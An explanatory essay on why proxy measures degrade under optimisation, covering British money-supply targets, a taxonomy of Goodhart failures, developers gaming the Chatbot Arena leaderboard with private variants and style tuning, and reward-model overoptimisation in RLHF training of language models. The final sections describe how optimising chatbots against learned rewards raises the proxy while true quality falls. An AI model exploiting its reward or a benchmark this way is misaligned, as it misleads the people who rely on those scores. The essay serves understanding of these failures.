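# Why proxy measures fail over time and how they are kept valid

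## Goals, proxies and the ways a proxy can fail

A proxy measure is a quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot observe directly, or can observe only late or at great expense. Schools mark exams because they cannot observe learning directly, and doctors track blood pressure because the stroke it may predict could be years away. Many proxies work well at first and then get worse, sometimes because people start trying to improve the number itself, and sometimes because conditions change even though nobody is targeting it. This decline is best known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, though the name now covers several failures with different causes and remedies.

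The goal is what the user of a measure wants to know or improve. The proxy is the measurable quantity used in its place. Validity is how well the proxy supports conclusions about the goal, for a stated use at a stated time.

Suppose a teacher wants pupils to be able to spell the two thousand most common words in English. Testing all of them would take days, so the teacher tests twenty chosen at random. A pupil who gets eighteen right can probably spell about nine in ten of the words on the whole list. Being able to spell the whole list is the goal, and the mark out of twenty is the proxy. The mark is good evidence of how much of the list a pupil can spell, as long as the twenty words are chosen at random and kept secret until the test.

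The next Friday, the teacher reads out the same twenty words, and some pupils have spent the week learning only those. Although the test and the marking are unchanged, a score of eighteen out of twenty no longer supports any conclusion about the other 1,980 words. Even the first Friday's results would be weak evidence if the head teacher used them to pick editors for the school magazine, because spelling and storytelling are different skills. Whether a test is valid therefore depends on what it is used for and when. A study that validates a measure for one purpose in one year is evidence about that purpose and year, and extending its conclusion to others requires further argument.

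The two Fridays differed partly in the optimisation pressure on the mark, meaning how strongly selection, reward or training pushes a proxy upward. There is almost no pressure when nobody records the quiz, and a good deal when it decides a scholarship.

### Goodhart and the British money supply

Goodhart's own example came from monetary policy, where the goal was low inflation. A central bank cannot set prices, and its interest-rate decisions affect them only after long and variable lags, so British officials turned to the stock of money as a more immediate guide. Broad money (M3) is notes and coin plus residents' deposits with British banks. Sterling M3 (£M3) excludes the deposits in foreign currency. Narrow money (M1) counts only cash and deposits that customers can draw on at once.

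The case for using the money supply to guide policy depended on the demand for money being stable. People and firms hold money in some proportion to what they earn and spend, and the proportion varies with interest rates. If that demand is stable, then velocity, the ratio of national income in current prices to the money stock, is predictable too, and anyone who knows how fast money is growing can estimate how fast incomes, and eventually prices, will grow. Needham, in *The 1981 Budget*, describes how the Bank of England formed a group in 1968 to test this. Its members were initially unsympathetic to the idea but found velocity "fairly stable". Their 1970 report, written mainly by Goodhart, added that changes in money had preceded changes in incomes.

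The government acted on these findings in 1971 by abolishing the ceilings on bank lending and undertaking to control broad money through interest rates. In March 1972 the Bank's equations implied that M3 would have to grow by 20% to accommodate the government's plans for the economy, and officials turned that forecast into an unpublished target. M3 grew by 27% in the first year, and by December 1973, when ministers gave the policy up in practice, it had grown by 72%. The prime minister, Edward Heath, disliked raising interest rates, so nobody was really holding the money supply down. At the same time, the demand equations from the 1960s had stopped fitting. The cruder link between money and later prices held up fairly well, since record inflation followed. Needham quotes William Allen, a former Bank director, as saying that no other episode in a century shows that link so clearly.

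Late in 1973 the Bank tried a different device, nicknamed "the corset", which penalised any bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a published threshold. Banks and borrowers got round it by moving lending to overseas branches, wholesale markets and commercial bills, which are tradable promises to pay that a bank guarantees but another investor can hold. The borrower still got credit and the investor still had something close to cash, but the business no longer showed up in £M3. When the corset ended in June 1980, some of this business reappeared in the figures. Over the next four months, according to the Bank of England's *Economic commentary* for March 1981, bank-guaranteed bills outside the banking system fell by almost £1.7 billion, equal to a third of the growth in recorded lending.

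In 1975, after the failures of 1971 to 1973, Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when officials try to steer by it. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a humorous "throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. His observation concerned countries with monetary targets, each of which had picked the monetary aggregate with the steadiest past link to incomes. By 1975 many links between aggregates and incomes had weakened. The oil shock and the property crash might explain this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that governments had picked.

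The most conspicuous overshoot came five years after the remark. In his March 1980 Budget speech, the Chancellor, Sir Geoffrey Howe, set a range of 7 to 11% a year for £M3 growth (Hansard, 1980). In the accompanying *Medium-Term Financial Strategy*, the government committed to reducing growth to about 6% by 1983–84. £M3 grew by 20% over the year to February 1981, or about 17.5% after the Bank of England allowed for business returning from outside the corset. M1 grew less than half as fast as £M3. Needham puts the £M3 overshoot for 1980–81 at eight percentage points. Howe conceded to Parliament that growth had been "well outside" the range (Hansard, 1981).

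If £M3 had still been a good guide, high inflation should have followed. In December 1980 a member of parliament asked Howe whether he expected inflation of a similar size in 18 to 30 months (Hansard, 1980). Howe answered that one had to look at monetary growth over a long period. But inflation fell from a peak of almost 22% in May 1980 to below 10% in April 1982. The economy was in a severe recession, and policy was much tighter than the £M3 figures implied. In *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, Hotson (2010) recalls that the Bank's Governor, Gordon Richardson, compared the situation at the time to seeing frost on the trees while the garden thermometer reads warm, and concluding that the thermometer is broken.

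Hotson, who was a junior economist at the Bank, also undermines the simple story in which economists find a law, a government relies on it and the law then fails. That story roughly fits 1971 to 1973, but not 1980. An internal note had already reported in 1977 that there was no simple equation for the demand for M3, and on Hotson's account the published targets served mainly to restrain public spending. Ministers in 1980 were relying on a relation that their own officials had stopped believing in. M1 is better evidence for Goodhart's remark, because it had no target and kept a much more stable link to incomes through the 1970s. Even that is not conclusive, because £M3 included the wholesale deposits that banks bid for when they needed to fund loans, and so might well have been the more erratic measure even without a target.

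By 1986 the government had hit only two of its last six annual targets for £M3, a measure of broad money, as the Governor admitted in a lecture, the Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*. The government dropped the broad money target in 1987 and used the exchange rate to guide policy for a while, until sterling was forced out of the European exchange rate mechanism in September 1992. The next month the Chancellor announced a target of 1 to 4% a year for inflation itself, which the Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (1993) describes. A later Governor concluded in a 1996 lecture, the Bank of England's *Evolution of the monetary framework*, that any intermediate target "can let you down". Britain had moved from a proxy to something much nearer the goal, though inflation must still be measured with a price index, which has problems too.

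### Campbell's law and Strathern's wording

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion through work on social policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says he arguably reached it first. Campbell held that the more a society bases its decisions on a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressures to corrupt that indicator, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

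People often treat Goodhart's, Campbell's and Strathern's claims as one law, but they differ. Goodhart said that a relation between two quantities tends to fail when an authority uses it for control. He gave no mechanism, and "tend to" leaves room for exceptions. Campbell said that the more a measure is used, the more corrupted it becomes, and that its use also damages what it measures. Spelling marks may mislead the teacher, for example, and lessons may also get worse because the class spends them drilling for Friday's test. Strathern said, without hedging or allowing for degree, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Read literally, this is too strong. A teacher who offers a small prize for spelling and tests new, secret words every week has made the mark a target but probably still has a good measure.

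Goodhart compared his remark with the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships that held before no longer do. He thought his version was a little more general. The authorities also have a reason to make a target look like a success, and may ignore manipulation when they see it.

### Four ways that optimisation breaks a proxy

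These formulations leave out how the damage happens. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, extending a list Garrabrant drew up in 2017. They call it a Goodhart effect when optimisation causes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They write G for the goal and M for the metric, and call whoever uses the metric the regulator. In the simplest case, the regulator keeps every option that scores above some threshold.

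Regressional failure happens because choosing the highest proxy values also chooses measurement error, so the chosen items disappoint. The model is M = G + noise. A high score usually reflects a high value of the goal together with some good luck, and the regulator cannot see how much of each. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, the expected value of the goal at a score of m is

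E[G | M = m] = mean + r(m − mean), where r = var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)).

Here r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. Suppose a test has a mean of 100, and true ability and noise each have a standard deviation of 10, which is a variance of 100. Then r is 100/(100 + 100), or one half. A person who scores 130 is 30 points above the mean, but only half of that is likely to be real, so their expected ability is 115. For a person who scores 140, it is 120. The higher scorer still has the higher expected ability, but the gap between score and expected ability grows from 15 points to 20. A more precise test narrows the gap. If the standard deviation of the noise is 5, r rises to 0.8 and the person who scores 130 has an expected ability of 124.

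In extremal failure, optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the user has fitted too simple a relation to a narrow range of data. Suppose the goal G depends on the proxy M as G = M − M²/100. While M stays between 0 and 10, the second term never exceeds 1, and a straight line fits well. But G peaks at 25 when M = 50 and is back at zero when M = 100. In the other version, the relation itself changes beyond some point. The model is G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is above a. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. Even a careful estimate of the link between readings and storm damage in ordinary weather will be wrong in a hurricane.

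Both of these failures can arise from selection alone, when the regulator chooses among existing options without changing them. Causal failure occurs when the regulator intervenes and changes the proxy through a causal path that does not pass through the goal. The result depends on which part of the system the regulator changes.

One possibility is that the metric and the goal share a cause. Two school tests, for example, may correlate because both reward general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains every pupil to the highest level of that skill, it no longer varies between them, and any remaining correlation comes from other factors. In the model, the regulator sets the shared cause X to its maximum, so the metric M and the goal G vary only through their separate error terms. The pupils may be better off, since both scores can go up. But each test now predicts the other less well, and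 further effort guided by either may be wasted.

The regulator may instead act on an intermediary, a link in the causal chain from goal to metric. For example, an infection raises body temperature, which raises the reading on a thermometer. A drug that lowers fever reduces the reading without treating the infection. If the drug holds body temperature constant, the reading no longer depends on the infection. The crudest intervention changes the metric directly, as when someone holds the thermometer under a cold tap or, in Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes the grades.

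Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failure can happen even when people understand how the system works. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills changes the wind by building them, even if the model is perfectly accurate on the day construction starts.

Adversarial failure occurs when other agents, with goals of their own, act on the proxy because something depends on it. Some had those goals before the metric existed and merely exploit it. Sellers of dubious pills, for example, wanted customers long before search engines ranked pages by the number of links pointing to them. Once the engines did, the sellers built webs of pages that linked to one another. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, the regulator's goal plus an error. The agent knows this and selects on M_A = G_A × X, which is large when its own goal and the error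 are both large. The regulator then takes the top scores, many of which are high because of X, and gets the cases that suit the agent. The agent's metric looks useless on its own because the product is also large when both factors are strongly negative, but the regulator's selection discards those cases.

Other agents have no interest in the metric until the regulator gives them one. In the model, the metric is then added to their existing goal, which becomes G_A + M_R. The usual example, which may never have happened, is that British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Breeding produced dead cobras by a route the authorities had not considered. Nobody would have bred cobras without the bounty, whereas the pill sellers would have looked for some trick whatever the search engines did. The corset is similar to the cobra case,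 because its penalty gave banks a reason to move lending off their books. Incentives can also do harm without any new causal route, if agents push the metric so hard that they cause extremal failure or make regressional failure worse.

### Drift

A proxy can also fail through drift, a change in its relation to the goal that comes from a change in the world while no one is optimising the proxy. A spelling list of the most common words from 1950 is a worse sample of the most common words today, even if no one has used the list since. Drift falls outside the four patterns because Manheim and Garrabrant define those as effects of optimisation.

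Part of the decay of £M3 looks like drift. According to the Bank of England lecture of 1986, the velocity of broad money rose fairly consistently from the end of the war until 1979, apart from a sharp break in 1971–73. After 1980 it fell by an average of 4% a year. One reason was that banks and building societies had begun to compete for savings. Accounts that paid no interest, or that required seven days' notice, made up 77% of the London clearing banks' deposits in 1975, 71% in 1980 and only 41% in 1985. As deposits paid better, they became a more attractive way to hold savings, so a rise in deposits became a weaker sign of future spending. Hardly anyone involved was trying to move £M3. But some of the competition followed from the removal of controls that officials had used to hold £M3 down, so it is hard to say how much of the decay was drift and how much was the banks' response to policy.

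### Objections to the classification

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional pattern is not what Goodhart meant. In the worked example above, the line that predicts ability from scores is the same at 130 as at 105. The test was imperfect before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards, so no regularity has collapsed. The post suggests keeping Goodhart's name for failures beyond this unavoidable error.

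This seems right as history. Manheim and Garrabrant say in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and the others originally discussed. But whether anything collapses depends on the measure used. In the example, the correlation between score and ability is 0.71 across everybody, but 0.37 among the 8% or so who score above 120. The prediction line has not moved, yet an employer who wants to rank shortlisted high scorers has a much weaker instrument than the overall figure suggests. The post mentions this effect and sets it aside. Goodhart's own case may also include some regressional failure. Governments picked the aggregate with the tightest past fit from several, and a choice like that favours fits that were partly luck. Some of the later disappointment would then have come without any bank changing its behaviour, though how much is unclear.

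The post also criticizes the "adversarial" category as too broad, because it covers both agents who falsify a report and agents who respond sensibly to a badly designed reward. Such a reward may be highest at the wrong outcome, or it may be highest at the right outcome but still give the wrong incentive locally. For example, suppose a tax takes 10% of incomes up to 50,000 and 15% of the whole income of anyone who earns more. A person who earns 50,000 keeps 45,000, while a person who earns 51,000 keeps 43,350. Manheim, replying below the post, agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed further work. Separating agents who exploit a metric from agents whose incentives the metric created is one step in that direction.

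Manheim also replies that every failure with several agents is one of the single-agent failures, brought on by conflicting goals or poor coordination. This partly answers a third complaint in the post, that the list defines some patterns by statistics and another by agents. If Manheim is right, "adversarial" describes who caused the failure, and the other three labels describe what happened to the relation between proxy and goal. Cobra breeding is then both adversarial and causal. The four patterns would therefore overlap, and giving such a failure only one label would leave out either who caused it or what happened to that relation.

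## Ranking chatbots by public votes

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks chatbots by public votes. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in 2023 and later renamed it LMArena. It is now a company called Arena. By 2025 its ranking had become the standard comparison of chatbots, and developers quoted their scores when they launched new models. Anyone can estimate roughly how much luck a score contains, and so how much regressional failure to expect when developers publish only their best results, but luck is not the ranking's biggest problem.

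### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper in which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the platform, avoids this with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players in sports and games. It gives every model a strength β and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

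P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j)).

A logistic regression estimates the models' strengths by finding the values that best fit all the votes (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*). Two models can be compared even if they never face each other, because they have opponents in common. The published score converts the strengths to the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of decisive votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51.4%.

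The score directly estimates how often visitors to the site will prefer a model's answers when they enter their own prompts. Most people who consult the ranking have a broader question, which model will be most useful to them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) gives some reasons the two might differ. Software developers are overrepresented among the visitors, and the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters. One released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Voters may also reward a confident answer without checking whether it is true.

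Even as an estimate of visitors' preferences, the score contains sampling error. If a model plays n battles against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known, its share of wins has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points. Near an even score, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. Real intervals are somewhat wider. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists the leading model in early September 2026 at 1507 ± 5 on 27,189 votes, where two standard errors by this calculation would be ± 4.

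### Publishing the luckiest of several scores

The site lets developers test unreleased models under code names. They see the results privately, and only the models they go on to release appear in the public ranking. Suppose a developer tests N variants that are all equally good and releases the one with the highest score. Each score is the same true value plus an independent error, so the published score is too high, on average, by the expected maximum of N errors. For normally distributed errors this comes to:

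| Equally good variants tested | Expected overstatement, in standard errors | In points, with 3,000 votes each | In points, with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 25 |

The first few extra variants matter most. Going from one variant to ten adds about one and a half standard errors, while going from 27 to 50 adds only a quarter of a standard error. Collecting more votes per variant shrinks the whole effect.

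Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models was appearing in fewer battles than its competitors. They combined records of about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The public records omit private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,800 live battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, they assigned it to that company, a method they acknowledge will sometimes be wrong.

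They found ten private variants from Google and none from academic laboratories. They also found 16 more from Meta on a separate ranking for image understanding. Private testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models.

Singh and colleagues also tried the tactic. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the organisers. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a confidence interval of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of 10 or 11. Identical models would therefore typically score around 12 points apart. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Luck alone would rarely produce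 a gap that wide, so voters probably preferred one version.

### Learning what voters like

Developers can also use the site to learn voters' tastes, because each battle gives the companies whose models take part a prompt from a real user. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Some of the imbalance comes from private variants, since each extra variant collects more prompts. The site also showed some models far more often than others. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

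To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another AI model as judge. The copy trained with no Arena data beat a comparable Llama model 23.5% of the time. The win rate rose to 42.7% with 30% Arena data and 49.9% with 70%, the latter a relative gain of 112% over the copy with none. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

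They interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model had learned the peculiarities of Arena prompts and had not improved in general. The flat exam results only weakly support this, because a multiple-choice exam does not measure how well a model writes an email or explains an error message, and training on real conversations could improve both. But the experiment suggests that a developer with more Arena data can raise a model's Arena score without making the model more knowledgeable. Having the previous month's data also helps because prompts recur. In January, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

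The mix of prompts also drifted. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, but a retired model keeps a rating based on the older mix. By the paper's count, the site had in effect retired 205 of its 243 public models but listed only 47 of them as retired. A small simulation in the paper, with four models and two kinds of task, showed that retiring one model halfway through could change the order of the rest.

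### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, said that "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the Maverick that people could download was a different model, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the LMArena version. The downloadable model ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

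On 8 April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena added that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers".

Luck cannot explain much of this thirty-place difference. The best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 13 points by chance if each received 3,000 votes, and in Singh and colleagues' test a gap of 38 points spanned only nine models. Voters almost certainly preferred the experimental version, and collecting more votes would not have changed that.

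Some of that preference was for style. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth when the site adjusted its ranking for length and formatting. Later that month, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emojis to the adjustment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and the model again ranked lower than in the unadjusted table. In their regression, length had by far the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings and about the same for a very positive tone. The coefficient for emojis was slightly negative, so emojis probably won few votes by themselves, even though they were the feature users noticed most.

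If a longer, warmer answer gets more votes without being more useful, the developer has raised the proxy without advancing the goal, which is causal failure. It is also adversarial, since Meta had its own reasons for wanting a high score. But fifth place is still far above 32nd, and the rest of the gap could come from unmeasured features of style, or the experimental version may have given better answers. The rankings alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

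### LMArena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised some changes but disputed most of the findings and denied favouring anyone. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge of secret favouritism, but a policy open to everyone still benefits the developers who test the most variants.

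LMArena also objected that open models made up 40.9% of the ranking's data, not the 8.8% the study had suggested. The disagreement is largely about which models to call open, since Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. LMArena explained the unequal exposure by saying that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, because this gave visitors a better experience.

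Arena also objected to the training experiment. ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so a 112% gain on it is not evidence of such a gain on Arena's site. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because of its 98.6% correlation with the site's ranking, but a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that training would raise both scores equally. The objection was fair in 2025. In October 2026, however, Arena reported that training on 5 million of its votes had lifted an image generator to second place in the live ranking. At least for images, then, training on Arena data can raise a model's rank among human voters.

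The main disagreement was over how much testing private variants raises a score. An early version of the study put the gain at around 100 points. LMArena replied that the plot behind this estimate used bell curves of an arbitrarily chosen width. The revised study simulates actual battles and gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although one of its summary boxes still lists 100 points for ten. LMArena's simulation, which used identical models, gave about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above.

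Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, distinguishes random error in variants' scores from real differences in how much voters like them. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points. By the regression formula for noisy scores, about 47 of the 50 points would then be real appeal to voters and about 3 would be luck.

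LMArena's answer on luck is correct in principle. Votes cast after release have errors independent of those that got the variant chosen, so the overstatement fades towards zero as they accumulate. The speed depends on whether the old votes still count. If a model enters with 3,000 votes and an expected overstatement of 13 points, 2,000 fresh votes reduce the overstatement to about 8 points, and 24,000 reduce it to between 1 and 2. Counting only the fresh votes would remove it at once. The delay matters because companies announce their rankings at launch.

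LMArena also said that the difference between the two identical Cohere models' scores was not unusual, since their confidence intervals overlapped. That is true, but it does not answer the complaint, because developers who publish the higher of two scores benefit from this ordinary noise.

Fresh votes don't correct for tuning, because they come from the same kind of visitor, who likes long and cheerful answers. They only measure the tuned model's appeal more precisely. LMArena maintained that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements", and in a statement quoted by The Decoder it called helping models optimise for people's preferences "a positive thing". This defence holds if visitors' preferences are the goal, in which case the experimental Maverick deserved its second place, but it doesn't address the needs of someone choosing a model to check a contract.

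### Repairs

In August 2024, before the dispute, the organisers, then called LMSYS (2024), introduced the main correction for tuning. Style control adds differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the regression. Each gets its own coefficient, so a model's strength no longer includes the estimated effect of style on votes. With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. The adjustment was apparently the default for ordinary chat by August 2025, since LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announces an exception for search.

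Li and colleagues say that this correction is only observational. If an answer is long because it explains its reasoning, the regression treats some of its quality as style. The regression also cannot correct for habits that nobody has thought to measure, and developers can look for such habits.

Under its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) marked a score as provisional only if the developer had privately tested more than ten variants at once, and removed the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. A developer that tested ten variants could therefore publish a score about 10 points too high without a warning. In September 2025, the site began putting a "preliminary" label on every model that had been tested anonymously, until the model received enough fresh votes.

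Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also addresses the Maverick problem. Developers who show a model on the site before its public release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The policy also sets the minimum for a listing at 1,000 votes, though Arena says the number is typically higher. The 2025 policy required 3,000, or fewer if the interval was already narrow enough. At 1,000 votes, the expected overstatement for 27 equally good variants is 22 points, so marking scores as preliminary matters more than before.

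Singh and colleagues asked Arena to limit private variants, perhaps to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena has done neither. A later version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", and the scores of unreleased variants remain private. Arena did start a public list of retired models, and since July 2025 it has given less weight to battles between models that appear often.

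There is little direct evidence of how well these repairs work. Style control clearly changes the order, but showing that the new order is closer to usefulness would require an audit measure, which is a second measure of the same goal that nobody is rewarded for raising. The changelog entry that introduced the preliminary mark does not report how far marked scores tend to fall, but outsiders could now check this using the full ranking history that Arena released in April 2026.

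To correct for inaccuracy, Arena introduced a ranking in July 2026 that gives 25% of the weight to whether a model's factual claims are true, based on more than 2 million labelled claims. This should prevent a model that voters like but that often gets facts wrong from ranking first. However, visitors had to switch the ranking on when it launched, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

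### The ranking in late 2026

The stakes have grown a good deal since 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. The site had collected more than 82 million votes by then.

The gaps between the top models have become very small. In the September 2026 table from 凤凰网, the first three models scored 1507, 1505 and 1504, and the whole top ten lay within 15 points. The leader would beat the tenth model in about 52% of decisive votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. Since November 2025, Arena has published a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position, and this range is a better guide than the position itself.

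Those 15 points are about what a developer could expect to gain by luck from testing 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each and listing the top scorer. The leader had 27,189 votes, enough for most of any such gain to have faded. A new model's score could still include much of it, and that week's eighth-place model, from Google, was newly listed with a preliminary score.

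## Training language models on a learned reward

Human comparisons are used to train chatbots as well as to rank them. A developer wants answers that people would judge to be good, but training involves scoring far more answers than anyone could read. The developer collects a limited number of comparisons, much like the votes on Chatbot Arena, and fits a second model to predict them. This reward model scores the chatbot's answers during training, and its score serves as a proxy for human judgment. The procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is a good case for studying extremal failure because training pushes the chatbot towards answers unlike any that people compared.

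### From comparisons to a reward

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Labellers see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. As on Arena, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the two answers' scores into each answer's chance of winning. If answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 0, A has a predicted 73% chance of winning. Training then moves the scores a little further apart if the labeller chose A, or closer together if the labeller chose B. Unlike Arena, which estimates one strength for each chatbot, a reward model can score any text, including kinds of answer that no labeller has seen.

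The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning the chatbot itself changes. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely next time. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

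average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the chatbot in training, π_ref is the chatbot before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving away from π_ref. Some developers use AI judges instead of labellers, or automatic checks such as unit tests instead of a reward model. Wang and colleagues argue that these are imperfect proxies too, since an AI judge has its own biases and a check on the final answer doesn't test how the model reached it.

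### What KL divergence measures

KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the chatbot from where it started. For each answer y, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average over the answers that the trained chatbot gives:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case in which someone discards every answer outside a chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's original probability. Keeping the top half of answers therefore gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, keeping the top 37% gives 1 nat, and keeping one answer in 22,000 gives 10 nats. KL divergence measures optimisation pressure in this setting.

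For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is only an upper bound. Suppose a chatbot answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Picking the best of 16 samples almost always gives the answer that the reward model prefers, but this at most doubles that answer's probability, so the divergence is at most 0.69 nats. For long answers, which rarely repeat word for word, the formula is close to exact.

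Because the formula grows with the logarithm of n, best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats. Reinforcement learning can go much further. On tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Researchers would need a huge number of human labels throughout training to find the point where a reward model's scores stop reflecting the true quality of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead simulated the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy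 and tracked how the gold model scored the chatbot's answers.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two simple curves fitted the gold score well as functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence. Their constants, α and β (different from the β above), depend on the proxy. The peaks below come from setting the slope of the fitted curves to zero, and the crossing points come from setting the score to zero.

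| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Peaks at | d = α/2β | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/4β | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Back to zero at | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

On these curves, best-of-n loses all its gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning also needs far more divergence to achieve the same gain, so the larger multiple does not show that it is safer per nat. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

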